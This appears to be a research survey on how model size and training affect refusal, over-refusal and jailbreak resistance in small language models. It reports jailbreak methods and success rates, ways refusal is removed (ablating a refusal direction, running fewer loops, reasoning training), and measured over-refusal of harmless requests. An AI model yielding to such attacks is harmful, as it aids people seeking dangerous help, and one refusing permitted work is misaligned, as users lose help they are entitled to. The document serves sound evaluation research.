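Models of the same size can also differ internally even when their refusals look alike. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen1.5 models of 0.5B, 4B and 7B on 1,000 safe answers, after first training some of them on 1,000 harmful answers. Afterwards, the models almost never complied with harmful requests. But when the researchers translated the activations into words, harmful goals and methods appeared somewhat more often in the models first trained on harmful answers. Those models also became unsafe sooner when trained on harmful answers again. This happened at all three sizes, and the difference in activations was largest at 4B, so it doesn't look like a weakness of the smallest model.

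### The same weights with fewer loops

One experiment changed how much computation a model did while leaving its parameters alone. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, used models that pass a prompt through the same block of layers several times:

$$h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $f$ is the block, and $h_k$ holds the activations after $k$ loops. Whoever runs the model can choose the number of loops, and fewer loops take less compute.

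Most of the tests used Ouro models of 1.4B and 2.6B parameters, which their developers had trained with four loops. The researchers gave them 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts at each number of loops. A separate safety model judged the answers, after a filter had removed those too garbled to be useful. These are the results for the reasoning version of the 1.4B model:

| Loops | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmless | Gives harmful help | Solves maths problems |
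|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 17.3% | 62.2% | 30.8% |
| 2 | 70.5% | 6.2% | 20.5% | 69.2% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 7.2% | 5.4% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 87.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% | 77.5% |

With two loops instead of four, the model kept 89% of its maths accuracy but gave harmful help over five times as often. A company that halved the loops to save money and checked only the maths scores might not notice the increase in harmful help.

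A probe on the model's activations could still separate harmful from harmless prompts, with an AUC of 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four. In all three models with full results, refusal declined much more than this separation did. It also declined more than maths ability, though that difference was statistically clear in only one model. The one-loop results are less certain because this model gave coherent answers to only 98 harmful and 75 harmless prompts.

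The researchers checked the result without generating any text, by measuring whether a sentence that starts to comply was more probable than a refusal. For harmful prompts, the compliant sentence was more probable 40.5% of the time with four loops and 77.0% with one. For harmless prompts, the rate barely changed. The check was consistent with the main result for the 1.4B models, but it showed no effect in the 2.6B reasoning model.

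To locate what was missing, Azizi and colleagues computed a refusal direction, the difference between the average activations on prompts the model refused and on prompts it answered. After one loop, this direction was still far from its final position in the 1.4B models. Removing it from the ordinary 1.4B model at four loops reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 95% to 13%. Adding it to the reasoning version at one loop raised refusals of harmful prompts from 32% to 91% and of harmless prompts from 49% to 69%. In the other two models, adding it raised both kinds of refusal about equally.

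This suggests that refusing a harmful request takes more computation than recognising it. But the models had learned to refuse only at full depth, so a lack of training at shallower depths could also explain the result. To separate the two explanations, the researchers gave the ordinary 1.4B model more safety training in two versions, one using the output of the last loop every time and the other using the output of a randomly chosen loop.

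At one loop, both versions of the model gave harmful help less than 1% of the time, but they did so by refusing many harmless requests too. The version trained the usual way refused 86.5% of harmless requests, and the version trained at random depths refused 58.5%. At four loops, the version trained at random depths refused 97.3% of harmful requests and only 17.6% of harmless ones, with no loss of maths accuracy.

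So a model can refuse nearly all harmful requests with one loop if its training covers that depth, but it still needed more loops to do this without also refusing harmless ones. The same training helped Huginn, a model that is built differently and can run for 32 loops. With this training, Huginn's rate of harmful help stayed at or below 4.0% at every depth. With the usual training, the rate reached 19.4% at four loops.

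A small ordinary model is still not equivalent to a recurrent one that stops early. When 2 of Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers were removed, refusal held up better than the model's other skills. It kept 89% of the difference between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, but only 63% of its maths ability.

### Small safety classifiers

A guard model only labels text as harmful or safe, while a general assistant has to recognise harm alongside everything else it does. A small guard model should therefore show how much a small network can learn about harm when that is its only task.

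*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes a classifier with 12.6 million parameters that reads the activations of an 8B Llama model. It scored 82.7% on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful and harmless responses, compared with 84.4% for WildGuard, a 7B guard model, and 71.8% for LlamaGuard2. These are F1 scores, which combine how many harmful items a classifier catches with how often its alarms are right. The result doesn't show that 12.6 million parameters are enough on their own, because the Llama model does most of the processing needed to understand the text.

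Llorente-Saguer's probes are a better test, because they run on models with about 1B parameters. With thresholds that allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, the probes caught 80% of harmful prompts on average. ShieldGemma, a 9B guard model from Google, caught 30% at the same false-alarm rate. The comparison favours the probes, since some of the test prompts came from the collections used to fit them, but it shows that a larger classifier isn't automatically better.

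Meta also offers Llama Guard 3 as a complete 1B classifier. In Meta's own English tests, its performance was fairly close to the 8B version's, but it raised more false alarms. A small network that only detects harm can evidently learn to recognise much of it, though it seems to be less precise on harmless text.

### Moral judgements and preferences

Alignment also involves values that have little to do with danger, such as fairness or loyalty. Reblitz-Richardson traced how OLMo-3-7B came to represent moral content, using fables, short moral stories and ethical judgements. The directions representing this content were close to their final form after 1,000 steps of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later training left them unchanged. A probe separated moral from neutral content perfectly at all 25 checkpoints. This suggests that the representation forms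 early, but also that the test was too easy to reveal much about finer moral distinctions.

A model may represent a value without applying it consistently. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then tried to fit the choices by giving each outcome a single utility score. The scores fitted the choices of more capable models better, and those models had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

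This is some evidence that small models lack stable values. But the researchers compared coherence with scores on a general knowledge test, which improve with training as well as size. A small model could also look incoherent because it has trouble comparing two descriptions. And coherent preferences aren't necessarily good. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that lives in some countries were worth more than lives in others.

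In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to list the values, rights and duties, including conflicting ones, that bear on thousands of everyday situations. They then trained much smaller models, the largest with 11B parameters, to produce such lists and to judge whether each value supports or opposes an action. People preferred the resulting lists to GPT-4's own. A model far smaller than GPT-4 can therefore learn to name competing values when it specialises in that, though weighing them in the middle of a conversation is harder.

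### Distinctions that may need more parameters

The smallest models do seem to lack some representations. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used probes to look for bindings, pairings that a prompt sets up, for example between a person and an object. In the Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, the probes did little or no better than chance, even at the end of pretraining. They clearly succeeded in the model with 1 billion parameters, and did about as well in larger ones.

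Many judgements of harm depend on bindings, even though bindings are not specific to morality. For example, whether to help with a malicious program can depend on who is asking, whose computer it is and who gave permission. A model that loses track of these bindings would have to treat a security researcher and an attacker alike, however well it recognises that malware is dangerous.

There is evidence that models with as few as 0.5B parameters can recognise obvious harm, so recognition doesn't appear to be the limit there. The evidence that models can distinguish harmful from harmless requests about the same subject starts at 7B. Llorente-Saguer's models and Schwarz's request pairs already exist, so using the pairs to fit probes on the models would be an easy way to test whether a 1B model can make this distinction.

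## Refusal calibration in small and large models

A model that refuses everything looks perfectly safe, so a test needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Many safety tests omit the harmless ones, and *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) showed how misleading this can be.

They studied attacks that encode a request to disguise it, mainly by swapping its letters for look-alike characters. They gave four models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, first in plain text and then encoded. The encoded requests came inside a template that said they were encoded and asked the model to work with the encoding. The table shows how often each model refused.

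| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Encoded, harmful | Encoded, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Testing only encoded harmful requests makes all four models seem safe, and Llama the safest. Llama also refused 99% of the harmless requests, so its refusals didn't depend on what was asked. Qwen scored lower on the harmful requests but still responded to their content. In two of the models, the template caused refusals of harmless requests even when the text inside it wasn't encoded.

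Refusing all encoded text isn't evidence that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, though it may be a sensible policy, since few honest users send such text.

### Separating discrimination from caution

A model can refuse a larger share of harmful requests because it has become better at spotting them or because it has become more cautious about everything. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, distinguishes these two causes. It assumes that each request gives the model some evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when the evidence passes a threshold. Harmful requests give more evidence on average, but some harmless requests give more than some harmful ones.

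Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests the model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.95)$ is about 1.64. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, $d'$ is the distance between the two groups in units of their spread, and $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means a model that refuses more readily. Here are three invented models:

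| Model | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmless | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 2.17 | −0.56 |
| B | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| C | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |

For model A, $z(0.95)$ is 1.64 and $z(0.30)$ is −0.52, so $d'$ is about 2.17. Model B has the same $d'$, although it looks much less safe and much more helpful than A. The two models differ only in their thresholds, so training that shifted A's threshold would turn it into B. Model C refuses as many harmful requests as B but is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. To refuse 95% of harmful requests, as A does, C would have to refuse about 72% of harmless ones.

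Encoding cut Llama's $d'$ from 2.7 to 0, Qwen's from 2.6 to 1.9, Tülu's from 2.6 to 1.5 and Mistral's from 2.0 to 1.0. Mistral's 38% refusal rate on harmful plain-text requests is less alarming than it looks, because much of the problem was a high threshold for refusing. But Mistral's plain-text $d'$ depends on a single refusal among 100 harmless requests, and $d'$ is unstable when either refusal rate is close to 0% or 100%. The measure also depends on how hard the prompts are, so values from different tests aren't comparable.

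We would expect a low $d'$ from a model with too little capacity to make the distinction, but poor training can also produce one. For example, Azizi and colleagues measured refusal rates in their 1.4B looped model, which was trained only at its full depth of four loops. Those rates give a $d'$ of 0.4 after one loop, 2.1 after two and 2.8 after four.

### Two verdicts on Qwen2.5-0.5B

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) found that refusals of harmful requests rose steeply with size in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct models. The requests came from StrongREJECT, a test set that includes questions such as how to plan a home invasion. The 0.5B model refused 55.6% of them and the 14B model 98.1%. Only the models of 3B and above refused more than 90%, which looks like a minimum size between 1.5B and 3B.

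Wang and colleagues got a very different result from the same 0.5B model. They judged only 9 of its 70 answers to undisguised harmful questions (12.9%) to be harmful. The 3B model did no better, with 10 out of 70.

Much of the gap probably comes from how the studies judged responses. Howe and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the model had answered the question, and they counted any answer as a failure to refuse. Wang and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether the response was harmful. A small model that misunderstood a question about burglary and gave advice on locking windows could fail the first test and pass the second. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) warns of the reverse problem, that a harm classifier will label a refusal of a harmless request as safe and so miss the over-refusal.

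*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) includes a human check of responses to harmful prompts. Of the 44 responses that did not effectively refuse, only 25 were harmful. Another 9 were partial refusals, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 offered a safe alternative.

The questions also differed. Wang and colleagues spread theirs evenly over 14 categories, including health and legal advice, where small models seldom gave harmful answers. Neither group ran the other's questions through its own judge, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from each cause. Neither reports how often these models refused harmless requests, so we can't calculate $d'$ or tell whether the 0.5B model's 55.6% reflects poor discrimination or just a high threshold.

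### Over-refusal within model families

The strongest evidence that size reduces over-refusal comes from Meta's Llama 3.2 models. In 2025, Deniz and colleagues found that the 1B model handled 57% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench correctly and the 3B model 94%, and concluded that size was important. Their later results cover more families. Higher scores in this table mean fewer wrong refusals:

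| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.3 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89.3 | 94.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.2 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 92.8 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.3 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 92.4 | 38.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.2 | 61.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 91.8 | 23.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 92.2 | 14.8 |

The 1B Llama answers more of these requests than GPT-OSS 120B does, and the 3B Llama does about as well as the 70B. Within Qwen3.5, going from 4B to 122B makes almost no difference. Developers' training choices matter more here than size does, at least from 3B upwards.

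The large gap between the 1B and 3B Llamas still needs explaining. Part of it seems to be a difference in threshold, because the 1B model also scored slightly higher on safety alignment (97.0 against 94.3). If we treat the overall scores for safety and over-refusal as refusal rates, $d'$ is about 2.8 for the 1B model and 3.1 for the 3B. This calculation is rough, since each score averages several tests and a safe response isn't always a refusal. But it suggests that the 1B model is only somewhat worse at telling requests apart, and that a good deal of its over-refusal is excess caution.

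The tie between these two models on XSTest may not mean much. Deniz and colleagues used all 450 of its prompts, of which 200 are harmful, so two models could get the same score by making different mistakes. Some of the refusals that count against a model on OR-Bench may be reasonable, because when *ORFuzz* (2025) asked people to rate prompts that OR-Bench presents as harmless, the raters classed about half as toxic.

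*FalseReject* (2025) compared larger Llama models and found no steady improvement with size. Its test set, also called FalseReject, consists of harmless requests written to be harder than those in older tests.

| Refuses harmless requests in | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 8.8% | 15.6% | 15.2% |
| OR-Bench | 3.5% | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| FalseReject | 48.1% | 31.5% | 42.5% |

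Results from other families are no more consistent. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked 16 models with 1B to 32B parameters to do ordinary classification tasks while playing people from various social groups. The choice of model affected false refusals more than model size did. Among the Qwen models, the 32B, the largest of an early series, did worst, refusing 17% of the time when asked to rate how offensive a text was. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused less than older ones, but Google's Gemma 2 refused more than the original Gemma.

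The largest current models also refuse some harmless prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they refused at most 2.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, but between 15% and 45% of FalseReject's. In commercial systems, a separate filter causes some of the apparent over-refusal. On the hard version of OR-Bench, Anthropic's filter blocked 17.4% of prompts before Claude Opus 5 finished answering, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. A small model running on a phone may have no such filter, so comparing it with a commercial service can mean comparing a model alone with a model plus a filter.

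### The correlation between safety and over-refusal

Across their full set of models, Deniz and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between jailbreak robustness and the over-refusal score. A higher over-refusal score means fewer wrong refusals, so models that resist jailbreaks better tend to refuse more harmless requests. Deniz and colleagues call this a safety tax.

Differences in threshold would make the correlation negative, because a cautious model does better on one measure and worse on the other. A model with a high $d'$ can do well on both, so differences in discrimination would make the correlation positive. A correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation, so models probably differ in both ways.

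Comparing the smallest and largest models in a family helps to separate these effects:

| Family | Sizes | Jailbreak robustness | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B to 122B | 54.5 to 99.2 | 69.0 to 79.0 |
| Gemma 4 | E2B to 31B | 45.6 to 73.6 | 69.7 to 85.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B to 27B | 53.5 to 48.0 | 84.3 to 94.6 |
| Llama 3 | 1B to 70B | 67.6 to 47.8 | 81.9 to 94.0 |

In Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, the larger model refuses fewer harmless requests and resists more jailbreaks, which a change in refusal threshold alone can't explain. In Gemma 3 and Llama, the larger model also refuses fewer harmless requests but complies with more jailbreaks, so it may just be more willing to answer. Lower over-refusal is therefore poor evidence of better judgement if a study measures nothing else. The jailbreak scores have the weakness that Zhang and colleagues identified, because they include encoded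 harmful requests but no encoded harmless ones for comparison.

### Discrimination at different sizes

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, calculated $d'$ directly. They gave ten open models the same 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests under 73 different set-ups, most of which added a system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's message. These are the average values:

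| Model | $d'$ |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.02 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 2.94 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2.82 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.29 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 2.11 |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.79 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 1.18 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 0.98 |

The larger Gemma and Llama models discriminate better than the smaller ones, but among the Qwen models the newer 35B beats the older 72B. Only the two Gemma models belong to the same generation, and their $d'$ differs by just 0.2. The rest of the table shows that much besides size matters. Nemotron, a 4B model that NVIDIA released in 2026, beats the older 7B and 8B models. Size also doesn't explain the low score of the Llama 70B distilled from DeepSeek's R1, which has less than half the $d'$ of the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and is well below the 4B model.

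The system prompts affected caution much more than discrimination. All the models refused more readily when told to refuse unsafe requests than when told to answer directly. More detailed instructions also made them more cautious, while average $d'$ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. A developer can therefore change a model's refusal threshold with a few sentences and no training, but can't count on improving its discrimination that way.

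These figures count only refusals, but a model can also be cautious by asking a clarifying question. Gupta and Tanwisuth scored such questions as failures to refuse, and they made up about a third of all responses in their wider experiment. Refusals may also understate what a model recognises. The probes that Llorente-Saguer fitted to models of about 1B had an average AUC of 0.982, equivalent to a $d'$ of about 3.0, though on easier prompts.

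### What training changes at a fixed size

Getting a model to refuse takes very little training. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with a 7B reasoning model that responded safely to only 38% of harmful requests, and found that ten examples were enough to make it refuse effectively. Training on a full set of short refusals raised the safety rate to 99.5%, but average accuracy on reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. Having the model rewrite the examples in its own words before training avoided much of that loss, with accuracy at 48.7% and a safety rate of 96.3%.

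The safety tests in that experiment contained no harmless requests that looked harmful, so the model may have become safe partly by refusing too much. Kim and Kim, who studied this problem in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), suspected that the stock apology at the start of most refusals teaches a model to react to alarming words. A model trained on such answers might refuse to explain how to blow up a balloon because it has learned to refuse questions about blowing up a house.

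To test this, they trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. One version of the safety answers contained an apology and an explanation of the danger, and another contained only the explanation.

| Model and safety answers | Complies with AdvBench | Complies with harmless XSTest | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, apology and explanation | 2% | 39% | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, explanation only | 2% | 71% | 2.6 |
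| Mistral-7B, apology and explanation | 1% | 49% | 2.3 |
| Mistral-7B, explanation only | 4% | 75% | 2.4 |

For $d'$ here, every response that doesn't comply counts as a refusal. Removing the apology made both models far more helpful. Llama also became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, though the gain was smaller on another set of harmful requests, where its compliance rose from 2% to 6%. Nearly all of Mistral's improvement came from a change in its refusal threshold. Explanations that named the specific danger worked better than general ones, raising Llama's compliance with harmless XSTest requests from 66% to 80%. Kim and Kim report the same trend at other model sizes.

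The mix of training examples has an even larger effect. Zbib and colleagues trained five models of 3B to 9B to refuse harmful requests in Arabic. When the training data contained only refusals, every model was refusing over 80% of harmless requests within 30 training steps. The researchers then mixed in ordinary helpful answers, which made up 95% of the best mixture for four of the models and 80% for the fifth. These are the results on about 12,000 human-written prompts:

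| Model | Harmful and harmless refusals before | $d'$ before | Harmful and harmless refusals after | $d'$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.1%, 9.5% | 1.87 | 92.8%, 22.6% | 2.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9%, 8.3% | 1.91 | 92.4%, 18.6% | 2.33 |
| ALLaM-7B | 86.2%, 19.4% | 1.95 | 92.3%, 16.5% | 2.40 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.6%, 10.6% | 2.08 | 92.8%, 22.0% | 2.23 |
| Fanar-9B | 74.7%, 28.8% | 1.22 | 90.0%, 14.0% | 2.36 |

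After training, all five models were better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests, as measured by $d'$. Both Qwen models also refused more harmless requests than before, so over-refusal rates alone would wrongly suggest that training had made them worse. Fanar, the largest model, had the lowest $d'$ at first, but its score nearly doubled without any extra parameters. The 3B model still scored slightly below the others after training, but was only 0.12 below the 7B version of Qwen. The researchers chose each mixture by its results on these same prompts, which probably inflates the scores a little.

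Further training with DPO mostly moved the 7B Qwen's refusal threshold. The model refused fewer requests of both kinds, and its $d'$ stayed at about 2.3. The 3B model also refused less, but its $d'$ dropped from 2.2 to 2.0.

Size seemed to matter more for prompts in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. Before the extra training, the 3B Qwen had a $d'$ of 0.3 and the 7B a $d'$ of 0.9, although the two had been almost level in standard Arabic. Training on standard Arabic raised these only to 0.5 and 1.0. The exact values are uncertain because the automatic judge was less reliable on Arabizi, agreeing with human annotators 77.5% of the time. The 3B model may be too small to handle Arabizi, or it may just need training examples in Arabizi, since none of the harmful training requests used it.

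## Jailbreak resistance in small and large models

Larger models tend to refuse plain requests more reliably than small ones, but some jailbreaks work better on larger models because they understand the jailbreak better. This suggests that lack of capacity is not the main reason small models give in to jailbreaks.

### Fifty-nine models and twelve attacks

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest study of small models, testing 59 from 15 families, plus two larger models for comparison, Qwen3-14B and StableLM-2-12B. They tested each model on the same 70 harmful questions under twelve attack methods. To label each response as harmful or not, they used a 13B classifier whose labels match those of human judges about 93% of the time.

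One of the twelve methods is to ask the question directly. Five others use the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes it more likely to comply. The remaining six put the question into a ready-made template, adjust a long template automatically, have another language model rewrite the question, or lead up to it over several turns.

For 61% of the models, the average success rate across all twelve attack methods was above 40%. More than a third of the models gave harmful answers to over half of the questions when asked directly, so attacking these models often requires no jailbreak.

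The correlation of +0.11 between size and average attack success hides stronger relationships with particular attacks. Larger models were more vulnerable to the two attacks that adjust a long template, AutoDAN (+0.44) and SimpleAdaptive (+0.50). Training data and general ability also had different effects on different attacks. In this table, negative numbers mean that models with more of the quality were safer:

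| Attack | Amount of training text | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | −0.49 | −0.71 |
| A searched string of tokens (PEZ) | −0.52 | −0.60 |
| A long adjusted template (SimpleAdaptive) | +0.15 | +0.55 |
| A gradual conversation (Crescendo) | +0.14 | +0.54 |

Models trained on more text were better at refusing plain requests but no better at resisting the two sophisticated attacks. More capable models were clearly worse at resisting those attacks. These are correlations across very different model families, and a developer who can afford more training text can probably also afford more safety training, so the extra text may not be what made the models better at refusing plain requests.

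### Three contrasts within families

Comparisons within a family remove some of these differences. Here are three pairs from Wang and colleagues' results, with the share of questions that drew a harmful answer:

| Model | Direct | AutoDAN | SimpleAdaptive | Gradual conversation | Average of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 75.7% | 65.7% | 80.0% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| StableLM-2-12B | 18.6% | 85.7% | 94.3% | 40.0% | 51.4% |
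| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.4% | 30.0% | 47.1% | 47.1% | 29.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.1% | 10.0% | 88.6% | 48.6% | 39.3% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 12.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.4% | 20.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 22.9% | 87.1% | 92.9% | 44.3% | 38.8% |

The StableLM pair is the strongest evidence for a minimum size. The 1.6B model answered direct requests four times as often as the 12B model, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models absorb safety training better. But StableLM-Zephyr-3B, an older model from the same company, answered only 30.0% of direct requests, so a 3B model can achieve much of the improvement. In the Qwen3 family, the rate of answering direct requests fell from 35.7% at 0.6B to 24.3% at 1.7B, and then only to 20.0% at 14B. The 12B StableLM was also more vulnerable than the 1.6B to both long-template attacks.

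In Llama-3.2, by contrast, the 3B model resisted jailbreaks less well than the 1B on eleven of the twelve methods. One method, SimpleAdaptive, accounts for about a third of the difference between their averages. Part of the 1B model's advantage probably comes from a general tendency to refuse, since Deniz and colleagues found that it also refused far more harmless OR-Bench requests than the 3B did.

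AutoDAN was the exception, succeeding three times as often against the 1B model. Yi and colleagues, who used a different judge, found the reverse, with AutoDAN succeeding 5% of the time against the 1B and 58% against the 3B. Their average success rate over five jailbreaks was also lower for the 1B, at 7.4% compared with 23.5%. The result for one attack on one pair of models can evidently differ between studies. Even models trained with the same recipe differ in which prompts break them, according to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), which covers models from 150 million to 1 billion parameters. Some of the difference between any two models may therefore be unrelated to size.

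Gemma-3-270M is one of the smallest of the 59 models but has the lowest average attack success, so it would rank as the safest by that measure. Both long-template attacks failed against it on every question but succeeded about 90% of the time against the 1B Gemma-3 model. Those two attacks account for most of the difference between the two models' averages.

### Resistance through incapacity

Wang and colleagues suspected that many tiny models resist complicated attacks because they can't understand them. To test this, they had another model rate each response's relevance to the harmful request on a scale from 1 to 3. The model families that had seemed most resistant to complicated attacks gave the least relevant responses, and their relevance fell the most between direct requests and jailbreaks. Their apparent resistance came from misunderstanding the request rather than refusing it.

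The test scored whole model families, so it doesn't establish what happened with Gemma-3-270M. But two attacks that nearly always work on the next size up failed completely on this model, which looks much more like difficulty processing long prompts than an ability to recognize harmful requests.

Yi and colleagues reached the same conclusion by reading the responses of three weak models, TinyLlama, MobileLlama and MobiLlama. The models often produced meaningless phrases instead of refusals, and the judge counted these phrases as harmless. Some attacks required the model to recognise a word drawn in keyboard characters or understand a rare language. Wang and colleagues also found that harmful requests in rare languages almost never worked on small models. Aziz and colleagues' 7B to 9B models could understand more of these languages, and they refused harmful requests in them much less often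 than in English.

Two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini show the same effect, even though they are the same size. One can read about 4,000 tokens at a time and the other about 128,000. The version with the longer window, which could take in more of the attack, was 12 to 16 percentage points more vulnerable to each of three attacks that use long prompts or conversations.

There are three reasons not to count this kind of resistance as alignment. First, it doesn't stop an attacker. MobileLLaMA-1.4B gave harmful answers to 52.9% of questions under AutoDAN and 77.1% when asked directly, so an attacker whose jailbreak failed could drop it and ask the question plainly. Second, a model that can't follow a long harmful prompt will also have trouble with a long recipe or contract. Third, the protection disappears when the developer makes the model more capable, which every developer is trying to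 do.

Average attack success is also a poor measure of robustness, since an attacker needs only one method that works. Gemma-3-270M still does best when each model is scored by the most successful attack on it, but that attack works 35.7% of the time. The rate is 92.9% for Gemma-3-1B, 94.3% for StableLM-2-12B and 95.7% for Qwen3-14B. On this measure, none of the 59 small models or the two larger ones is robust.

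Small and large models also differ in how much harm a successful attack can do. When TinyLlama answered a question about injuring people, it mostly repeated generic phrases about sharp objects. Wang and colleagues found that the repetition rate in harmful answers was 0.8 for the 3B model Dolly but below 0.05 for the two larger models. A jailbroken 1B model is therefore less useful to a criminal than a jailbroken 14B model with the same attack success rate. This lowers the risk from small models but doesn't make them better aligned.

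### Different training at the same size

Seven releases of TinyLlama's chat model, all with 1.1 billion parameters, had average attack success rates from 25.7% to 58.8%. That spread is wider than the gap in any of the three pairs above, though weak comprehension may account for some of the low rates.

Three small models became easier to jailbreak after DPO. MiniCPM-2B complied with direct requests more often, and its average over all twelve methods rose from 41.7% to 60.5%. The averages for the 1.8B models H2O-Danube and H2O-Danube2 rose from 53.3% and 55.7% to 62.7%. The DPO models often began to refuse and then complied anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that preference data about general helpfulness, with few safety examples, teaches a model to be agreeable and weakens the refusals it learned earlier. The problem seems to be the data rather than DPO, since Saha and colleagues made models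 of 1B to 2B safer with a version of DPO that gave safety nearly all the weight.

Three 1.5B models learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1 or its relatives. The one trained without particular attention to safety had an average attack success rate of 28.9%. STAR1, which also learned to reason about safety, averaged 6.7%, and RealSafe, trained similarly, averaged 1.6%. So 1.5 billion parameters are enough to resist most of these attacks.

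Wang and colleagues don't report how often STAR1 and RealSafe refuse harmless requests or how relevant their responses are, so these models may have achieved their low rates partly by refusing too much. Still, like the 1.5B model trained with *EASE*, they are evidence against the idea that jailbreak resistance needs at least 4B parameters.

Reasoning training can also greatly weaken jailbreak resistance across a wide range of model sizes. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that it raised attack success from under 5% to between 60% and 95% in models from 0.6B to 32B.

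Compressing a model by storing its parameters in fewer bits, as phones do, reduces the information it can hold without changing its parameter count or original training. If jailbreak resistance took up scarce capacity, compression might weaken it. But Wang and colleagues found that compressed Qwen2.5 models were slightly more robust, and the best method lowered attack success by 15.9%. Yi and colleagues found that compressing the 1.5B version did no clear harm and sometimes helped slightly. Wang and colleagues think compression filters out noise that attacks exploit. It might also make the model slightly worse at following the attack, so these results are only weak evidence that resistance needs little capacity.

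Developers can also add safeguards around a small model. Meta's Llama Guard 3-1B, which screens prompts before they reach the model, roughly halved the success of most attacks but reduced SimpleAdaptive's by only 2%. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly cut attack success to between 54% and 86% of its original level in the better-trained families. It did little for the weaker families and had no effect on some of them, so a reminder seems to help only models that have already learned what to refuse.

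### What happens as models grow

These results fit a pattern in which better training, and to some extent greater size, makes a model less likely to answer a plain harmful request, but the added ability can make it more vulnerable to attacks that work only if it understands them.

In Qwen2.5, Yi and colleagues found that direct harmful requests succeeded 7.9% of the time at 0.5B and 0.8% at 3B, while the average success rate for five jailbreaks rose from 34.3% to 50.4%. Jailbreak success seems to keep rising with size in much larger models, for at least one attack that depends on reasoning. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych, 2025) found that this attack worked about 8 to 12 percentage points more often on larger models than on smaller ones in the same family, with sizes up to 70B.

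Other studies found a less regular relationship between size and resistance. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that attack success peaked at a middle size in each family it plotted, at 14B for Qwen2.5, 9B for Qwen3.5 and 12B for Gemma. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), which covers 40 models, found that parameter count within a family poorly predicted how hard a model was to break. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven models of 3B to 14B from several families. Larger ones tended to be safer, but the trend was not statistically significant, and the study's judge had not yet been checked against human judgments.

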